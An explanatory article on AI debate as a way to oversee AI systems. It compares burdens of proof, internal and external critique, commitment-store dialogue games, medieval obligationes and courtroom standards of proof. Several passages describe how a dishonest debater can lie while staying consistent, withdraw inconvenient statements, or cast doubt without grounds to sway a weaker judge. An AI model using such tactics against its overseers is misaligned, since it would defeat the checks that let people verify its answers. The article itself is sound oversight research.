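# Burden of proof and internal versus external critique in AI debate

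## AI debate, the burden of proof and two ways to attack a claim

AI debate is a method of supervising AI in which two AI systems argue before a judge who knows less or is less capable than they are. The judge can be a person or a weaker AI model. Developers use the verdict to check an answer or to train the debaters. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) set out the method, and researchers have since varied who speaks, in what order, and what the judge hears. Like a trial, a debate needs rules about who has to prove what and which objections count. These rules matter most when the judge still cannot tell who is right at the end of the debate.

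### Why a judge needs help

Training an AI system usually means rewarding it for good outputs, which requires a person or program that can tell good outputs from bad. This is often easy. A test suite can check code, and a person who couldn't steer a robot through a backflip can still see whether the robot landed one.

Other outputs are too long or too subtle to inspect. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, give the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to confirm that it does what the client wanted. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, describe an AI agent that carries out a quantitative social science project. The finished paper rests on many choices, most of which could reasonably have been made differently. The agent might also compute hundreds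 of statistics for different subgroups and write up the most surprising one. A reader who saw only the paper could easily miss that the result had been selected this way.

A second AI that looks for faults would help, since it could point to a few lines of the contract that the lawyers could read quickly. But this AI may be mistaken or invent faults, and the judge may be no better at checking an objection than at checking the contract. Irving and colleagues note that answers can have flaws, alleged flaws can have flaws of their own, and so on. They propose that two systems take turns pointing out flaws until they reach a point that the judge can settle alone.

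### A round of debate

Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Only one debater can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

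Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The dispute is now about a fact concerning passports rather than a comparison of two destinations. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language companion to the paper, describes the endpoint as a claim "simple enough for direct judging". The debate stops when one debater resigns, expecting that no further statement will change the judge's mind. It does not stop because the judge feels certain, since a judge who had forgotten about the passport might have felt certain after hearing "Bali".

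The debaters follow a single line of argument, without listing other considerations such as the beaches of Bali or the temperature of Alaska in February. A debater who abandons that line loses. If Alice had dropped Alaska and proposed Hawaii at her second turn, Bob should have won, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. Irving and colleagues concede that this is an unnatural way for people to talk, but they defend it for fully trained systems, which they assume will open with their best arguments.

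Narrowing the dispute can save the judge a lot of work. For example, Alice claims to know how many primes there are below 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion). The judge cannot count them, so Alice must also say how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half by subtraction. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two figures is wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice splits that half, Bob chooses again, and after forty halvings only one number remains, which the judge tests to see whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues generalize this idea to prove that, with perfect play, a judge with modest computing time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

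With real debaters and judges, the method depends on the hope that, in the same paper's words, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Shah and colleagues say that avoiding getting caught in a lie has to be harder than refuting one. A guessing game suggests why this might be true. Two debaters can see a photograph of a cat, but the judge cannot. Alice says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who is arguing that the animal is a dog, has to explain the green, so he calls it a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and the argument continues until they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice reveals. Bob has to keep inventing details that fit together, while Alice only has to look at the picture. Even so, OpenAI concedes that people may be too limited to judge even the simplest disputed fact,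 or may believe whatever they want to believe.

To find out whether an opponent adds anything, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer and nobody opposes it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) credits the idea to Michael and colleagues. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) distinguishes assigned-role consultancy, in which the experimenter picks the answer to defend, from open-role consultancy, in which the consultant picks it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) prefer the open form, because making a consultant defend an answer it would never have given makes consultancy look artificially weak and debate correspondingly good. They compare open-role consultancy with a one-sided kind of debate, in which a proposer gives an answer and a critic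 says whether it agrees.

### Three meanings of "burden of proof"

Lawyers distinguish several duties that ordinary speech lumps together as the burden of proof. Prakken and Sartor, in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, separate a burden of production from a burden of persuasion. The burden of production is the duty to offer some support for a claim, or some ground for an objection, when challenged. Little evidence is needed to meet it, and lawyers sometimes call this amount a "scintilla". The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the judge, and a party that fails to do so loses. The standard of proof is how strong the case must be, which is "more probable than not" in civil cases and "beyond reasonable doubt" in criminal cases.

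The default verdict is the result when neither side has met its burden. In court, it follows from the burden of persuasion. A judge left in doubt decides against the party that bears this burden, but need not think that party's claim is false. In AI debate, it is useful to name the default separately because designers often don't specify a burden of persuasion, and the game still has to end with a winner.

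In the holiday dispute, suppose Bob doubts that the passport will be late. A rule of production determines whether Alice must show a processing time or Bob must show that a faster service exists. A rule of persuasion determines how sure the judge must be of the delay before ruling out Bali. If the judge ends up with no idea how long passports take, Bali is accepted or rejected by default.

Irving and colleagues never use the phrase "burden of proof", yet their game distributes all three. A debater has to expose only one flaw in the opponent's case, however many arguments the opponent gave. Write q for the question, x for Alice's statement and y for Bob's reply, and let H(q, x, y) = 1 mean that the judge sides with Alice. She can win a two-step debate only if

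∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1.

Alice needs a statement that Bob cannot refute with any possible reply, so the burden of persuasion falls on whoever makes the claim. This standard would be too harsh for arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence, so in those arguments the debaters can state how confident they are in each point, and an opponent may attack only overconfidence.

A debater who objects also has to give something up. In the photograph game, each debater may reveal one pixel. If Alice describes the colour of a pixel and Bob does not use his own pixel to contradict her, he has in effect admitted that she is right. The judge should reward a debater for pleading ignorance only if the debater argues successfully that the question is too hard. For instance, Alice might say that a board game will run too long to settle in 100 moves. She then has to hold out for 100 moves while Bob tries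 to beat her sooner.

In newer formats, each model's written instructions set out the same duties. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studies reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the rewards. Alice solves a mathematics problem and Bob criticises her solution. The judge is told to mark the solution incorrect if it cites an advanced outside result without proving it, so Alice bears a burden of production for every such citation, even when the theorem is genuine. Bob's task is to find a single error that changes the final answer. In the "Honest Broker" version, he confirms that the solution is correct if he finds none. In the other version, he must never say that it is correct and instead directs the judge to the part that most needs attention, so he can cast doubt without producing any grounds for it.

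The judge in this format must choose Alice or Bob rather than answer "undecided", and its instructions contain no standard of proof, so a judge in doubt falls back on whatever leaning it already has. The judge is sampled eight times and its votes are averaged, which softens the result. For example, six votes for Alice give her a reward of 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

Li and colleagues state the debaters' duties explicitly in the rules. Alice must decompose her claim into sub-claims. Bob must then either dispute one sub-claim or show that the decomposition is too sensitive to small errors. Suppose Alice's claim holds if most of the published papers on a subject support it, and she reports that 50 out of 99 do. One bad paper would overturn the result, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Alice loses even if all 50 are sound, because fragile arguments lose by default under these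 rules, whether or not anyone has refuted them.

Defaults also change what debaters try to do. In *How should AI debate be judged?*, posted on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers, abramdemski (2020) considered how to judge a debate in which both debaters give the same answer. Another participant had suggested a coin flip, but that gives the second debater no reason to search for a different answer, and training may stall. Awarding ties to the first debater gives the second a reason to search, but once the first has given the best answer, the second does best by choosing a plausible lie. In the same thread, Christiano proposed that the judge assume by default that a speaker could have defended any unchallenged statement in the time remaining. This assumption gives the statement no support when no time remains.

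Each of these choices reduces one kind of error but increases another. A default in favour of the proposer leads the judge to accept more wrong answers (false acceptances), while a default against the proposer leads the judge to reject more right ones (false rejections). For training, Elasky and colleagues consider false acceptance the worse error, because it teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas a false rejection only withholds a reward. Someone who needs an answer today might weigh the two differently, because a false rejection leaves them without one.

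### Internal and external critique

Rules also have to settle what sort of objection wins. Suppose a debater says that an auditor finished a report in March, then says a few turns later that the report discusses something that happened in May. The opponent can point out that a report finished in March could not discuss what happened in May. This is an internal critique, or consistency attack. It uses only the debater's own commitments, which are the statements that bind the debater because they asserted or conceded them, sincerely or not. Alternatively, the opponent can produce the file record, which shows that the auditor finished in June. This is an external critique, or truth attack, and its evidence is independent of anything the debater has said.

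The internal critique proves that at least one of the two statements is false, without showing which. The auditor may have finished later than March, the date may be right and the debater may have misremembered the contents, or both statements may be wrong. The external critique proves that the March date specifically is false. It doesn't show whether the remark about May is true, and a report from June could well discuss May.

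A judge can assess an internal critique with little more than the transcript, which helps when the judge cannot examine the evidence. But linking the two statements always takes some background knowledge, which can mislead the judge. For example, the judge might assume that a report finished in March could not discuss a conference in May, when the conference was already planned. The debater may also escape the critique by equivocating, for example by using "finished" to mean the first draft in March and the signed version in June. An external critique is only as good as the judge's grounds for trusting the record. Irving and colleagues likewise require that the judge have grounds for trusting whatever debaters reveal, and observe that nobody can usefully debate a coin flip if the coin stays hidden.

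Neither attack necessarily decides the debate. If the question is whether a company hid a loss, the date of the report may hardly matter, and an honest debater can get a date wrong. A debater who has made an innocent slip also has a motive to keep defending it, which is one reason the same paper considers using a fresh agent at every step. Consistency doesn't prove truth either, since an internal critique cannot expose a careful liar who says "March" throughout and never mentions May. Much therefore depends on how the rules establish a debater's commitments. They can use a public record (a commitment store) or cross-examination, in which a debater questions the opponent or a separate copy of it.

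The two kinds of critique can work together, as they do in the count of primes. Alice's figures for the two halves of a range must add up to her total, so if the total is false, the figure for at least one half is false too. Internal critique repeats this step on smaller and smaller ranges until one number remains. Testing whether that number is prime is an external critique, and it shows exactly which statement was false.

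How much a contradiction matters also depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the debater who described the report has to persuade the judge of the whole account, the contradiction between March and May defeats it, since the two statements cannot both be true. If the opponent has to show that a particular statement is false, the opponent still needs the file record. Anyone who designs an AI debate therefore has to decide who should lose when the debaters have neither proved nor refuted a claim, and how much it should count to show that an opponent contradicts itself, compared with showing that its claim is false.

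## Formal dialogue systems: recorded commitments and contradictions

To hold a contradiction against a debater, a judge needs a record of what the debater has said and a rule about which statements still count. The modern study of such rules began with *Fallacies* (1970), a book by the logician Charles Hamblin. Hamblin treated an argument as a game in which two players speak in turn. Each player has a commitment store, a running list of the statements that player must answer for. Later authors added rules about when players must defend a statement, when they may take it back, and what they must do if two of their statements conflict.

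### Hamblin's game

Hamblin's main example is a game he called the Why-Because System with Questions. Walton (2011) describes its five moves in *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System*:

- A player asserts A, which puts A in that player's store.
- A player says "No commitment A", which takes A out again. A player who never accepted A can say the same thing to make that clear.
- A player asks whether one or more statements are true.
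- A player asks "Why A?", which requests an argument with A as its conclusion.
- A player says "Resolve A" to an opponent who has accepted both A and not-A, and who now has to say which.

Pavlova (2017) writes in *What Hamblin's Formal Dialectic Tells About the Medieval Logical Disputation* that under Hamblin's original rules, an assertion also enters the listener's store, with some exceptions. A player can even take on a commitment from a question before answering it. If one player asks "Did he leave in March or in April?", both stores gain the statement that he left in one of those two months.

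Hamblin made the idea more exact in "Mathematical models of dialogue" (1971). A dialogue is a numbered sequence of moves, each of which pairs a speaker with an utterance. The rules state how a legal dialogue of n moves may continue to n + 1, which defines the set K of legal dialogues within the set D of all possible ones. Mackenzie (2011), who attended Hamblin's seminar, gives the simplest case in *What Hamblin's Book Fallacies Was About*. After the question "Is it the case that p?", the other player must speak next and either affirm p, deny p or say they are unsure. A referee can enforce this rule by reading the transcript, without knowing the subject.

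The same is true of the stores. Prakken (2006), in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, a review of the field, finds a few update rules in nearly every system. If C is the speaker's store, then

asserting or conceding p changes C to C ∪ {p};
retracting p changes C to C − {p};
challenging p leaves C as it was.

A commitment need not be a belief. Hamblin defines speakers' commitments as what they have said, what they have agreed to, and whatever clearly follows from either. Prakken gives the example of a defendant who knows he is guilty but maintains his innocence in court. He is committed to his innocence, and the prosecutor can test that claim against the rest of his story without knowing what he believes. This is a considerable advantage when the speaker is an AI system, whose beliefs are hard to establish.

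Godden (2010), in *The importance of belief in argumentation*, objects that changing people's commitments doesn't really settle a disagreement, because the change has to outlast the discussion and guide what they do afterwards, which requires a change of belief. The objection is strong when two people are trying to convince each other. In AI debate, the judge's belief matters most, and an insincere concession can still help the judge if the conceded statement is true.

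### Challenges and resolution demands in DC

Hamblin's rules left a loophole that lets a player keep a challenged claim without defending it. In Walton's simplified version, a player who is asked "Why A?" may withdraw A, offer B together with "if B then A", or assert A again.

Jim Mackenzie closed the loophole in 1979 with a system called DC, which he designed to study circular arguments. Yuan, Moore and Grierson (2003) set out an amended version in *Computational Agents as a Test-Bed to Study the Philosophical Dialogue Model "DE"*. When Black asks "Why p?", the system removes p from Black's store and adds the challenge. White must then withdraw p or support it with a statement that Black is not challenging, so White cannot answer by repeating p. The same rule blocks longer circles. If White supports p with q and Black challenges q as well, White cannot use p to support q.

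A player who offers q in support of p is also committed to "if q then p". The opponent can therefore accept q and still deny that it supports p.

In DC, a player may demand a resolution only if the opponent's store contains an immediate inconsistency, or if the opponent has withdrawn or challenged something that follows immediately from that store. "Immediately" means roughly in one step. From p, "if p then q" and "if q then r", q follows immediately but r does not, so Mackenzie does not hold players responsible for remote consequences that they may not have noticed. A player asked to resolve an inconsistency must withdraw one of the conflicting statements. If the demand concerns a consequence, the player may instead affirm that consequence.

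Like Hamblin, Mackenzie put each assertion in both participants' commitment stores, on the principle that silence means consent. A listener who disagrees has to challenge the statement. Yuan and colleagues tested this arrangement by programming two agents, Simon and Chris, to debate capital punishment under DC while a program acted as referee. Simon said that capital punishment was acceptable, and the statement entered both stores. Chris then said that it was not acceptable. Simon demanded that Chris resolve the contradiction, although Chris had asserted only the second statement.

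In another debate, Simon asked Chris whether capital punishment was acceptable when both answers were already in both players' stores. DC forbids players to state what both have accepted, so the referee rejected "yes" and then "no", and Chris could only claim to be unsure. Over four debates, the researchers judged 19 of the agents' 258 legal moves to be fallacious and 24 of the referee's 35 interventions to be mistaken. These rates are weak evidence about skilled debaters, because the agents chose their moves at random and the researchers used their own judgment of what was fallacious. But the contradiction attributed to Chris would arise for anyone who used these rules. A judge who rewards internal critique needs a record that separates each debater's statements from the opponent's.

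### Assertions, concessions and hidden commitments

Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe drew finer distinctions in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), which describes two games. Rigorous persuasion dialogue (RPD) tests what follows logically from the players' commitments. Permissive persuasion dialogue (PPD) is for disagreements about a subject and is closer to AI debate.

In PPD, each player has a store of assertions and a store of concessions. Players must defend their assertions if challenged but need not defend their concessions, so a player can grant a point for the sake of argument without having to prove it. Players must respond to every challenge and argument in the opponent's last turn. They must concede or challenge each premise of an argument, including the unstated link between its premises and conclusion.

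A third store holds what Walton and Krabbe call dark-side commitments. These are assumptions that players bring to the discussion, often without realizing it, and that stay fixed throughout. Including them is appealing because many contradictions involve an assumption the speaker never states. But the rules of PPD refer to them, so readers can't tell from the transcript alone whether every move was legal. Prakken leaves them out of his analysis because they are hard to model on a computer.

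In one of Prakken's examples, a player argues from an opponent's concessions. White wants to establish a. Black has already conceded f and has used j as a premise. White argues that f and j together imply a, and Black accepts this. Black's commitments now imply White's thesis, so the rules require Black to concede a or give up one of the statements that lead to it. Black gives up f. If the dialogue stops there, nobody has won, because neither player has conceded one of the other's assertions or retracted one of their own.

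White's argument was good by the standard Hamblin thought appropriate to debate. *Wittgenstein's Influence On Hamblin's Concept Of 'Dialectical'* (2010) quotes Hamblin's view that an argument from accepted premises may fail to demonstrate truth and still be good in a sense that matters more in practice. But White's argument worked only as long as Black kept accepting the premises.

### One dialogue under three retraction rules

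The disputed audit report shows how much depends on retraction. In fact, the auditor finished it in June. Alice claims that the auditor finished in March, and Bob disputes this. Four statements matter:

- m: the auditor finished the report in March.
- l: the covering letter has a March date.
- d: the report quotes a speech given in May.
- k: if the report quotes a speech given in May, the auditor did not finish it in March.

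Both debaters accept k at the start. Walton proposes a set of such common knowledge, which players agree on at the outset and cannot retract. The table uses DC's challenges and resolution demands, but it puts each statement only in the store of the debater who asserts or concedes it. This avoids false contradictions like Chris's. "l → m" means "if l, then m".

| Turn | Move | Alice's store | Bob's store |
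|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Both accept k | k | k |
| 1 | Alice asserts m | k, m | k |
| 2 | Bob challenges m | k, m | k |
| 3 | Alice offers l in support of m | k, m, l, l → m | k |
| 4 | Bob concedes l and asks whether d is true | k, m, l, l → m | k, l |
| 5 | Alice affirms d | k, m, l, l → m, d | k, l |
| 6 | Bob demands that Alice resolve the conflict between m and d | k, m, l, l → m, d | k, l |
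| 7 | Alice withdraws m and l → m | k, l, d | k, l |

The contradiction appears at turn 5, when d and k together imply that m is false. At turn 7, Alice cannot withdraw m alone, because the letter and her claim about what it proves would still imply m. PPD forbids retracting a statement that the speaker's other commitments still imply, and in DC Bob could demand another resolution. Once she has withdrawn both, her remaining commitments imply that the auditor did not finish in March.

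Bob has won without offering any evidence of his own. Walton describes this as good strategy in a persuasion dialogue, saying that a player should make few commitments and draw as many as possible from the opponent.

If retraction is free, Alice can instead withdraw d at turn 7 and keep m. Her store is then consistent, and if Bob asks about the speech again, she can decline to commit herself. To get any further, he has to open the report and show the judge the quotation, which is an external critique. *Risk Agoras* (McBurney and Parsons, 2000) describes a system for debating whether a chemical causes cancer that allows free retraction. Participants may not contradict themselves, but they may retract a claim at any time and then assert the opposite. This suits scientists, who ought to change their minds when the evidence changes, and protects honest debaters who misspeak, but it also lets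 dishonest debaters abandon any statement that causes trouble.

Penalizing retractions to solve this can lead Alice to withdraw the wrong statement. Suppose the judge deducts a point for each withdrawal. Giving up the March date loses her two points, since she must also give up l or l → m, whereas giving up the speech loses her one. She saves a point by withdrawing the true statement and keeping the false one. PPD's rule for deciding the winner has a similar effect. A player who retracts their main claim loses, so Alice will give up anything else first. A judge could do better by keeping the withdrawn statement in view and asking Alice why she changed her mind about it.

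If the rules forbid retraction, Alice loses at turn 5, and so would an honest debater who had made an innocent mistake. But a careful Alice will foresee the contradiction and deny that the report quotes the speech. Her store then contains k, m, l, l → m and not-d, which are consistent. Because she cannot retract her first lie, she has a reason to tell a second one to protect it.

### Give grounds or withdraw

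Bob's challenge at turn 2 obliges Alice to offer some support for the March date or give it up. In PPD, a player whose assertion is challenged must give at least one argument for it in the next turn. This is a burden of production, and Walton calls it local because it attaches to one statement at one point in the dialogue. A global burden applies to the whole discussion and determines who has won at the end. Hamblin avoided the term "burden of proof" in his own system and spoke of players having the "initiative".

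Alice meets the local burden with the covering letter, although the letter may have accompanied an early draft. The burden still puts more of her case on record. She had made one claim before turn 2, and after turn 3 she has added one about the letter and another about what it proves, either of which Bob can attack.

Walton reports that Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford question whether this burden is necessary. They ask why a rule should force debaters to support each claim when they already want to persuade each other and will lose if they don't. Walton considers the question legitimate. The answer seems to depend on the default verdict, which is how the judge rules when undecided. Alice has every reason to support her claim if the default verdict goes against her, but if it favours her, she may prefer to say as little as possible, and only a rule can make her say more.

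Prakken's own system has a default outcome at every stage of a dialogue. A statement stands unless it has received an attack that itself still stands, and a bare challenge counts as an attack. Alice is therefore ahead after turn 1, Bob after turn 2, and Alice again after turn 3. If she had fallen silent after Bob's challenge, she would have lost. PPD, by contrast, can run out of turns without a winner, and in that case it doesn't help a judge who has to name one.

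Prakken distinguishes games that end only when one player gives in from games whose result can depend on something else, such as a court's decision. A court can convict a suspect who never confesses. AI debate is similar because a debater can lose without retracting anything. The commitment store can inform the judge's decision but can't replace it.

### What the critic owes

The rule "give grounds or withdraw" can be abused if challenges carry no burden. Bob can ask why m, then why l, then why Alice believes whatever she says about l, and so on indefinitely. Prakken calls this filibustering and points out that a player can avoid losing just by continuing to challenge premises. Jan Albert van Laar and Erik Krabbe call the critic's counterpart to the burden of proof the "burden of criticism," and several dialogue systems impose something like it.

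The mildest version restricts what a critic may challenge. In DC, a critic who challenges an immediate consequence of their own commitments must either accept it or withdraw one of the commitments it follows from. Walton exempts common knowledge (his example is that Los Angeles is in California) from the duty of defence, and a stricter version of his system forbids players to challenge it. That ban prevents the silliest challenges, but someone must decide beforehand what counts as common knowledge, and nobody can challenge a false statement that gets onto the list.

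Another approach, described by Prakken, is to let a third party respond to a challenge by shifting the burden of proof to the challenger, who must then argue for the challenged statement. It would be strange to ask this of a critic who thinks the statement is false, but it discourages critics from challenging statements they could easily confirm.

McBurney and Parsons require more in their system, where participants attach a grade of confidence to each claim, such as "confirmed", "probable" or "plausible". Suppose Alice calls the March date "probable" and Bob contests this. If anyone queries his objection, he must immediately give the claim a different grade or assert its negation with a higher grade than Alice's. Anyone may then ask for his argument, which he must provide. Once Alice has argued for her claim, she need not defend it further unless someone offers a counterargument.

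Under these rules, Bob cannot win just by expressing doubt. The critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiment who never had to admit that a solution was correct would have to take a position. But the rules also make some useful criticism harder. A critic may correctly sense that an argument is too weak without having an alternative to defend, and if the rules prevent that critic from objecting, the judge will accept more wrong answers.

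Critics also need room to ask questions whose purpose is not yet clear. In one of Prakken's examples, a witness says that a suspect was at home with him on a certain day. The prosecutor asks whether the witness is a student, and then whether the day fell in the summer holiday. The witness says yes to both, and the prosecutor asks whether all students are away in the summer. If the prosecutor had needed to justify the first question, the witness would have anticipated the last one. Prakken's own rules, which tie each move to an earlier one, do not allow this exchange. The systems of Mackenzie and of Walton and Krabbe do, but they also let players make irrelevant moves. A rule against irrelevant questions therefore saves the judge's time but removes one of the best ways to expose a contradiction.

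### Staying consistent with a false statement

The *obligatio* (plural *obligationes*), a game played by medieval logicians, shows how far internal critique can go. An opponent puts forward a typically false statement, called the positum, which the respondent agrees to defend. The opponent then proposes further statements one by one, and the respondent must concede, deny or doubt each. The respondent wins by avoiding contradiction until time is up, and otherwise loses.

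Pavlova sets out the rules of Walter Burley, a fourteenth-century logician. The respondent must concede whatever follows from the positum and the earlier answers, and must deny whatever conflicts with them. Burley calls all other statements irrelevant, and the respondent answers them according to the facts, or expresses doubt if the facts are unknown. If the positum is that the auditor finished in March, and the respondent has conceded k, the respondent must deny that the report quotes a speech given in May, even if the respondent can see the quotation in the report.

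Pavlova cites Catarina Dutilh Novaes for the result that the respondent always has a winning strategy unless the positum contradicts itself. To see why, let S be the set containing the positum and all the answers so far, and suppose that S is consistent when the opponent proposes q. If adding q to S and adding not-q to S would each produce a contradiction, then S would imply both not-q and q, so it would already be inconsistent. At least one answer therefore keeps S consistent, and a respondent who starts with a consistent positum can avoid contradiction by choosing such an answer every time.

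To follow this strategy, the respondent has to recognize everything that S implies, but none of the statements in S has to be true.

A rule that rewards only consistency therefore cannot distinguish a truthful debater from a sufficiently skilled liar. A record free of contradictions is evidence of truthfulness only if truthful debaters keep one more often than liars do. Suppose truthful debaters avoid contradiction in 90 debates out of 100, and liars in 60. If the judge starts with even odds, a clean record raises the probability that a debater is truthful to 90/150, or 60 per cent. If liars improve until they also avoid contradiction in 90, the probability stays at 50 per cent. Training debaters under such a rule would tend to make liars improve in this way.

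The defence of internal critique is that a false statement becomes harder to maintain as the questions accumulate. For example, under Burley's rules, suppose the positum is again that the auditor finished in March, and the opponent proposes, "Either the auditor did not finish in March, or the report is in Latin." The positum neither implies this nor conflicts with it, so the respondent must answer according to the facts. The auditor actually finished in June, so the statement is true and the respondent concedes it. The opponent then proposes that the report is in Latin, and the respondent must concede this too, because it follows from the positum and the earlier concession. The opponent could have used almost any other falsehood in place of the Latin, and a judge can see that this one is false by glancing at the report, which is in English.

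A liar in an AI debate need not cooperate this much, because nothing obliges a liar to answer irrelevant questions truthfully. Denying the first statement would have avoided the trap, but the liar has to notice the trap first, and each new answer has to be checked against more earlier statements. Ten statements contain 45 pairs that might conflict, and twenty contain 190. Some conflicts, like the one between m, d and k, involve three or more statements. Truthful debaters who know the answers don't need to do this checking, because true statements never contradict each other.

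Facts that the respondent cannot deny make it even harder to stay consistent. Pavlova shows this with an argument from the philosopher Boethius. The positum is that existing things are good "by participation", meaning that they share in goodness without being good in themselves. This is consistent on its own. But the opponent also begins with fixed facts, among them that everything tends toward the good and that everything tends toward what is like it. The respondent concedes that things tend toward the good, denies that they are good in themselves, and concedes that everything tends toward its like. It follows that things do not tend toward the good, which contradicts the first concession, so the respondent loses.

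In general, a respondent can defend a false statement only if it is consistent with the fixed facts. Each independent fact added rules out more falsehoods, and a complete description of the world would rule out all of them. These facts must come from outside the respondent's own choices, so the more an internal critique relies on them, the more it resembles an external one.

The way facts enter the game also matters. Pavlova traces the respondent's defeat to Hamblin's version of the *obligatio*, in which the opponent presents the facts, the positum and the first question in a single move. The respondent must accept them all or refuse to play. The contradiction was there from the beginning, and it depended on the unstated premise that what is good by participation is not good in itself. The same procedure could defeat an honest respondent if one of the supposed facts were false, so a fair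 version would let the respondent dispute each fact before it became binding.

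## Burdens of proof and inconsistent witnesses in courts and competitive debate

A dialogue game can run out of turns without a winner, but a court has to reach a verdict. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, note that a judge may not answer *non liquet* ("it is not clear"). They argue that an AI system that decided a case on weak evidence without applying the rules on burden of proof would bypass "a cornerstone of procedural justice". Debate judges also have to name a winner. People in both institutions have had a long time to see how skilled advocates exploit the rules.

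### Three burdens in a trial

In a jury trial, the judge decides whether a party has met its burden of production. If a party bears this burden on an issue and offers no evidence, the judge can rule against that party without sending the issue to the jury. The burden of persuasion matters only if the issue reaches the jury.

The burden of producing evidence and the burden of persuasion can fall on different parties. *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (Gordon, Prakken and Walton, 2007) gives the example of a California murder trial in which the defendant admits the killing but claims self-defence. The defence has to produce some evidence of self-defence. Once it has, the prosecution must persuade the jury that the defendant did not act in self-defence. In a civil case about the same killing, the defence would also have the burden of persuasion.

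Prakken and Sartor add a tactical burden, which no law assigns. A party bears this burden whenever it expects to lose an issue unless it says more. Suppose a defence witness testifies that the victim attacked the defendant with a knife. The prosecution now has a strong reason to respond, so it calls a witness who says that the defendant had time to run away. The defence may then need to respond. If it does, the tactical burden has moved twice, while the burden of persuasion has stayed with the prosecution.

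The designers of an AI debate can set the first two burdens in the rules, but the tactical burden depends on how each debater expects the judge to react. A debater who is safely ahead has no tactical burden, so it cannot replace a rule that assigns the burden of production.

### Which premises need support

Carneades, named after a Greek sceptic, is a computer model that takes the arguments made so far and works out which statements a judge could justifiably accept. It does not say who speaks when. Each argument supports or opposes a statement, and each of its premises belongs to one of three types:

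- An ordinary premise needs support at once, even if nobody has questioned it.
- An assumption stands until somebody questions it, and then the party relying on it has to support it.
- An exception defeats the argument if it turns out to be true, and the opponent has to provide the evidence for it.

If the participants or the judge have already accepted or rejected a premise, the model follows that decision.

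In the dispute about the audit report, Alice argues that the auditor finished in March because the covering letter is dated March. The letter's date could be an ordinary premise, so Alice would have to produce the letter. The claim that the letter accompanied the final version could be an assumption, which Bob can put in doubt just by asking about it. The possibility that somebody backdated the letter could be an exception, so the judge would consider it only if Bob had evidence.

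This arrangement limits a critic's ability to stall a dialogue by endlessly asking "why?" Theorists disagree about whether a critical question should suspend an argument by itself or only when the questioner has evidence. Gordon and colleagues think the answer depends on the question. If a party relies on an expert, an opponent can ask whether the expert's opinion is based on evidence, and the party then has to show that it is. But an opponent who suggests that the expert is unreliable should have to support the suggestion, because documenting one instance of unreliability is easier than proving that there has never been any.

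Someone still has to sort the premises beforehand, and how they are sorted can decide the case. If the rules made "the letter accompanied an early draft" an exception, Bob would need evidence from the auditor's files. If he had no access to them, Alice could still rely on a letter that may prove nothing. Civil procedure sometimes puts the burden on the party with better access to the evidence. The same principle would put more of the burden on Alice in an AI debate where only she can see the files.

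### One set of arguments, two verdicts

Carneades accepts a statement if it meets the standard of proof assigned to it. An argument is "defensible" if all its premises hold. The model defines three standards, here in order of increasing strength:

- Scintilla of evidence requires at least one defensible argument for the statement.
- Best argument requires a defensible argument for the statement that outranks every defensible argument against it.
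- Dialectical validity requires at least one defensible argument for the statement and none against it.

The ranking comes from outside the model. In a criminal trial, the jury decides which testimony is stronger, and it may not be able to rank one witness above another.

Gordon and colleagues apply these definitions to the murder trial. The prosecution argues that the defendant killed with malice, which the defence accepts, and that this is murder under the law. The argument has an exception for self-defence. At first every statement needs only a scintilla of evidence, so the murder charge stands and the prosecution has met its burden of production. The defence witness's account of the knife attack then provides a scintilla of evidence for self-defence, so the exception applies and the charge no longer stands.

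The standard for self-defence now changes, because the dispute has moved from the burden of production to the burden of persuasion. In a criminal trial the prosecution has to disprove self-defence, so in the model self-defence stands unless the best argument against it outranks the best argument for it. The prosecution's witness says that the defendant could have run away. If the jury cannot rank the two witnesses, self-defence stands and the murder charge fails. In a civil case with the same testimony, the defence has to prove self-defence under the best-argument standard. Neither witness outranks the other, so self-defence fails and the claim about the killing succeeds.

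The table shows what happens under each standard when a statement has one defensible argument for it and one against it.

| Judge's ranking | Scintilla of evidence | Best argument | Dialectical validity | Criminal standard for self-defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument for is stronger | Met | Met | Not met | Met |
| Judge cannot rank them | Met | Not met | Not met | Met |
| Argument against is stronger | Met | Not met | Not met | Not met |

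The best-argument standard and the criminal standard differ only in the middle row. This row matters a great deal in AI debate because the judge knows less than the debaters and may often find two arguments equally convincing.

The other two standards are less suitable for a final verdict. A statement and its denial can both meet the scintilla of evidence standard, so meeting it can show that an issue deserves a hearing but can't settle it. Dialectical validity lets any defensible objection, however weak, defeat a claim, so a critic who can always find something to say would win nearly every debate. Gordon and colleagues do not claim that any of their standards matches a legal one, and they leave "beyond reasonable doubt" for later work. They mention Prakken and Sartor's suggestion that one argument should count as stronger only if it is stronger by a large enough margin. The right margin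 depends on how harmful false acceptance and false rejection would be.

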